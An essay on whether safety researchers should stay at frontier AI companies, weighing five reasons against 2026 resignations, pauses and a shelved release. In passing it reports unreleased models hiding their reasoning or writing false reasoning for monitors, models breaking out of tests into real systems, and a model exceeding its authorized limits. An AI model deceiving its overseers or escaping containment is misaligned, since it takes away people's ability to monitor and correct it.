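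Coxon worked on training models, which usually makes them more capable, while Hubinger and Marks work on making them safe. The first test for an official is whether the job requires something that no result could justify. An engineer who shares Hubinger's estimate and trains stronger models is knowingly adding to a risk that everyone will die, and almost none of the people at risk have agreed to it. That needs an extraordinary justification, even though it isn't the same as killing them. A safety researcher is trying to reduce the risk, so her job does not fail this test just because her employer creates the risk. Coxon's decision to leave and his colleagues' decision to stay may therefore both have been right.

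The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thinks a wiser world would not yet let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence, and that the only workable excuse for trying is that someone else will do it anyway. One reader replied that the essay was "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

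People who accept such figures may feel that any chance of reducing the risk justifies staying. If 8 billion people could die, a researcher who lowers the risk by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average. But if her work helps the company go faster and raises the risk by the same amount, it causes 80,000 deaths on average. The size of the danger makes it more important to know whether she is lowering or raising the risk, but she can't work that out from the size alone.

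### "My replacement would care less"

A safety team decides which faults to look for and when to stop looking. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone will keep testing after someone who thinks she exaggerates would have stopped. If the company replaces her with that person, it may release a model with a fault she would have found.

Carlsmith doesn't say this about himself, only that he is especially well placed to do the work. He worries that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people most concerned about AI safety. That would make the argument weak there, because the company could probably replace one of them with another who cares as much. The argument is stronger at a company with fewer such people. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so a worried researcher may be harder to replace there. Researchers who choose an employer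 for its concern about safety therefore give up much of this argument.

A researcher who leaves may also not be replaced. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. A researcher who expects her team to be broken up if she leaves has a stronger reason to stay than one who expects a less careful successor. But if managers would do that, they may not be paying much attention to the team now.

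### "Safety research needs the newest models"

Carlsmith lists alignment research on the newest models, with the results shared publicly, among the things AI companies are unusually well placed to do. This argument became stronger in 2026. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the companies' most advanced unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders cannot study behavior that appears only in models they cannot use, and people at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use.

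This is the best of the five reasons. A researcher can name the fault she is working on, say why she needs the unreleased model, and point to other companies that could use her results. The reason does not cover a colleague who spends the year writing reports that help get a model released.

This reason for staying would also become weaker if outsiders got similar access. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei now wants the law to require outside evaluators with "employee-like access". If such evaluators could run the same experiments, a researcher would need some other reason to work at the company.

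The company's control over publication is another difficulty. Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about AI in general, but he needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there. He thinks this is reasonable, and says that if he could no longer write as much as he wants, that would be a strong reason to leave. Still, the company can withhold the results that best justify a safety researcher's presence there.

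### "Someone has to be there at the critical moment"

A few employees may one day see that a model is dangerous before anyone else does. Managers are more likely to believe people they know and trust, so someone who resigned a year earlier may be unable to help. Carlsmith includes "freaking out at the right time and in the right way" among the useful things Anthropic could do. He also thinks the company should use its "crying danger" points wisely, because its warnings are unusually credible.

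For an individual, this reason easily becomes the effectiveness trap, since there is usually a newer model to wait for. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, someone who waits for unmistakable evidence of danger may never see it.

Staying to influence a critical decision passes only if the researcher can name the decision and say roughly when it will come. Anthropic's staff could do that at the end of 2026. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft, and said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. A researcher who can judge whether the alignment work is good enough has a specific decision to influence. If training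 starts in January against her advice, she will learn something about how much her presence would matter at the next critical moment.

She would also have to decide for herself what counts as good enough. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic's governance, argues that the company has no clear rule for when it would stop building larger models. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, but that doesn't specify what evidence would convince it. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

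### "This company is better than its rivals"

If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for a careful company to be among the leaders, where it can set standards that others copy. Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic. Coxon described the same belief more critically, saying Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

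Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, left shortly before Coxon. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the belief that your company is the most trustworthy reinforces itself. It gives you an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to excuse. It also gives you a reason to think badly of your competitors, because the better they are, the harder it is to justify racing them. Zarkesh says he did not see how far this had affected his own reasoning until he had left.

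People who leave have reasons to think they were right, but Coxon independently told Axios of what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia at Anthropic about OpenAI and China. Zarkesh also credits the company with valuable research and real sacrifices, though he is no longer confident that the world is better off because it exists.

The argument would also justify staying at any company except the worst. A researcher at the second most careful company can point out that the third is less careful, and so on down the list. The leading companies' records in 2026 don't make it obvious how to rank them either, since both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke out of tests and into real computer systems.

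A researcher has to show what her own staying adds. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that Anthropic's overall effect on the world is not decisive for him. He thinks people who join a harmful institution should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever it is doing, but that their particular work can have the opposite effect. By that standard, safety research could be justified even at a reckless company, and engineering that speeds up a company could be wrong even if the company is careful.

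### "Insiders shape decisions"

Carlsmith points out that an employee with influence over safety can directly affect how her company trades safety off against its share value. Alex Turner's case suggests how hard that can be. Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a Pentagon deal that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google signed the deal, and in July 2026 Turner announced his resignation. Google says it still opposes mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Turner replies that those commitments aren't binding.

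Turner did nearly everything the tests require. He named the decision, found allies, told his superiors what he wanted, used the influence he had and left when that failed. He had more support than most insiders can expect, though his failure does not show that insiders never change anything.

Other departing researchers have described becoming disappointed more gradually. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time before reaching "a breaking point". Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026. He was proud of his work, but wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", Global News reported.

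David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes a former OpenAI safety employee, probably Robinson, who thinks the company's safety culture is broken. He wants AI companies to bring in experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, so that no single human error or machine failure can cause a disaster. If he is right, a conscientious insider is a poor substitute for a system that works even when she is overruled or makes a mistake.

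### Did insiders cause the restraint of 2026?

The companies did hold back several times in 2026. After the summer break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to PBS, and both paused some training. In September, OpenAI paused training more widely, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic then delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects.

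Nolan comes closest to crediting insiders with any of this. She describes a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development, then writes that the summer pauses were "partly in response". But she offers no evidence for the link, such as a statement from an executive. The companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, which was reason enough to pause. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, so any effect the letter had on the pace there didn't last.

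The shelved release is better evidence for the value of ordinary safety work than for the value of dissent. Employees ran the tests that found the fault, and OpenAI might well have released the model without those tests. But no public account shows that the employees had to overcome resistance to get the release shelved. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of November, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*, so the delay was short.

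Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company acted "proactively". His safety staff may have persuaded him, or he may not have needed persuading. He was also asking Congress and other companies to accept limits, which would have been hard to do without accepting some himself. An Anthropic spokesperson mentioned pretraining delays in Mills's article of November 24, so the decision came before both her report of frightened employees and Zarkesh's letter two days later.

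The delay may not have hurt Anthropic's business much. Smaller-scale research continued, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), and the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and a six-week delay offsets little of that gain. Carlsmith was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing good at a serious commercial cost, and this delay gives him little reason to reconsider.

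In February 2026, however, Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, as The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes. There is a case for the change, since a company that stops alone may only fall behind. But Anthropic already employed many safety researchers, and either they failed to save the pledge or some of them agreed to drop it. The November delay shows that the company can still hold back without the pledge, but its employees can no longer cite that promise when they ask for another delay. Anyone who had taken a job there because of the pledge should have reconsidered staying in February.

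Most of the influence that outsiders can see belongs to people at the top. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly warned about AI the day before Coxon did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and stayed at the company. By late November Sam Altman was promoting Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. OpenAI had also published figures on how quickly its underlying models were getting better at predicting text, which companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", though he notes that limits based on such figures might suit OpenAI. Pachocki directs the research that the limits would slow, so his influence is weak evidence of what a researcher on a safety team can do. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

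At least one resignation had a visible effect. Public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. Other factors also contributed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points out that researchers had quit with similar warnings for years, and that the summer's break-ins had made people more willing to listen. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive newspaper story beforehand.

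Hubinger and Marks probably helped him by staying, because a company can dismiss a critic who left after four months more easily than two team leaders who confirm what he says. Anyone can also verify this use of their influence, unlike an argument in a meeting. But they confirmed the danger without asking Anthropic to make a particular decision, so it is hard to say what they achieved inside the company.

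### How to check the reasons

Researchers could test all five reasons against evidence, though some of it is confidential.

| Reason | Evidence that would support it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement would care less | New hires in similar posts dropped tests or approved releases that the people before them had opposed | A former team member, a year after the departure |
| Research needs the newest models | Results that nobody could have obtained with released models, and other companies using them | Outside evaluators with access to both |
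| Someone must be there at a critical moment | A decision, a date and a warning sign, all written down beforehand | A trusted person who has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| This company is better than its rivals | A better record on one list of promises, delays and incidents, applied to every company | Anyone, mostly from public records |
| Insiders shape decisions | Plans that changed after a recorded objection, compared with what managers intended before it | A director or evaluator who can read internal records |

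Evaluators embedded in the companies may be the most useful people to check a researcher's reasons for staying. They can see things an outside friend cannot, and could tell her whether her objections had changed anything. They should not own shares in the company, though they would still depend on it for access.

Shares are a problem for the researcher too, now that Anthropic is publicly traded. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi. Carlsmith tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see Anthropic's shares lose value, but admits that some risk of bias remains. A researcher who gave up her shares and stayed would be easier to believe when she said she was needed for the work.

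An outsider may also reject the danger itself. Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously. He also says the leading companies run on "a religious energy", and thinks that working inside them distorts people's understanding of technical progress. A safety researcher who disagrees with his estimate should be able to explain why without relying on how many of her colleagues agree with her.
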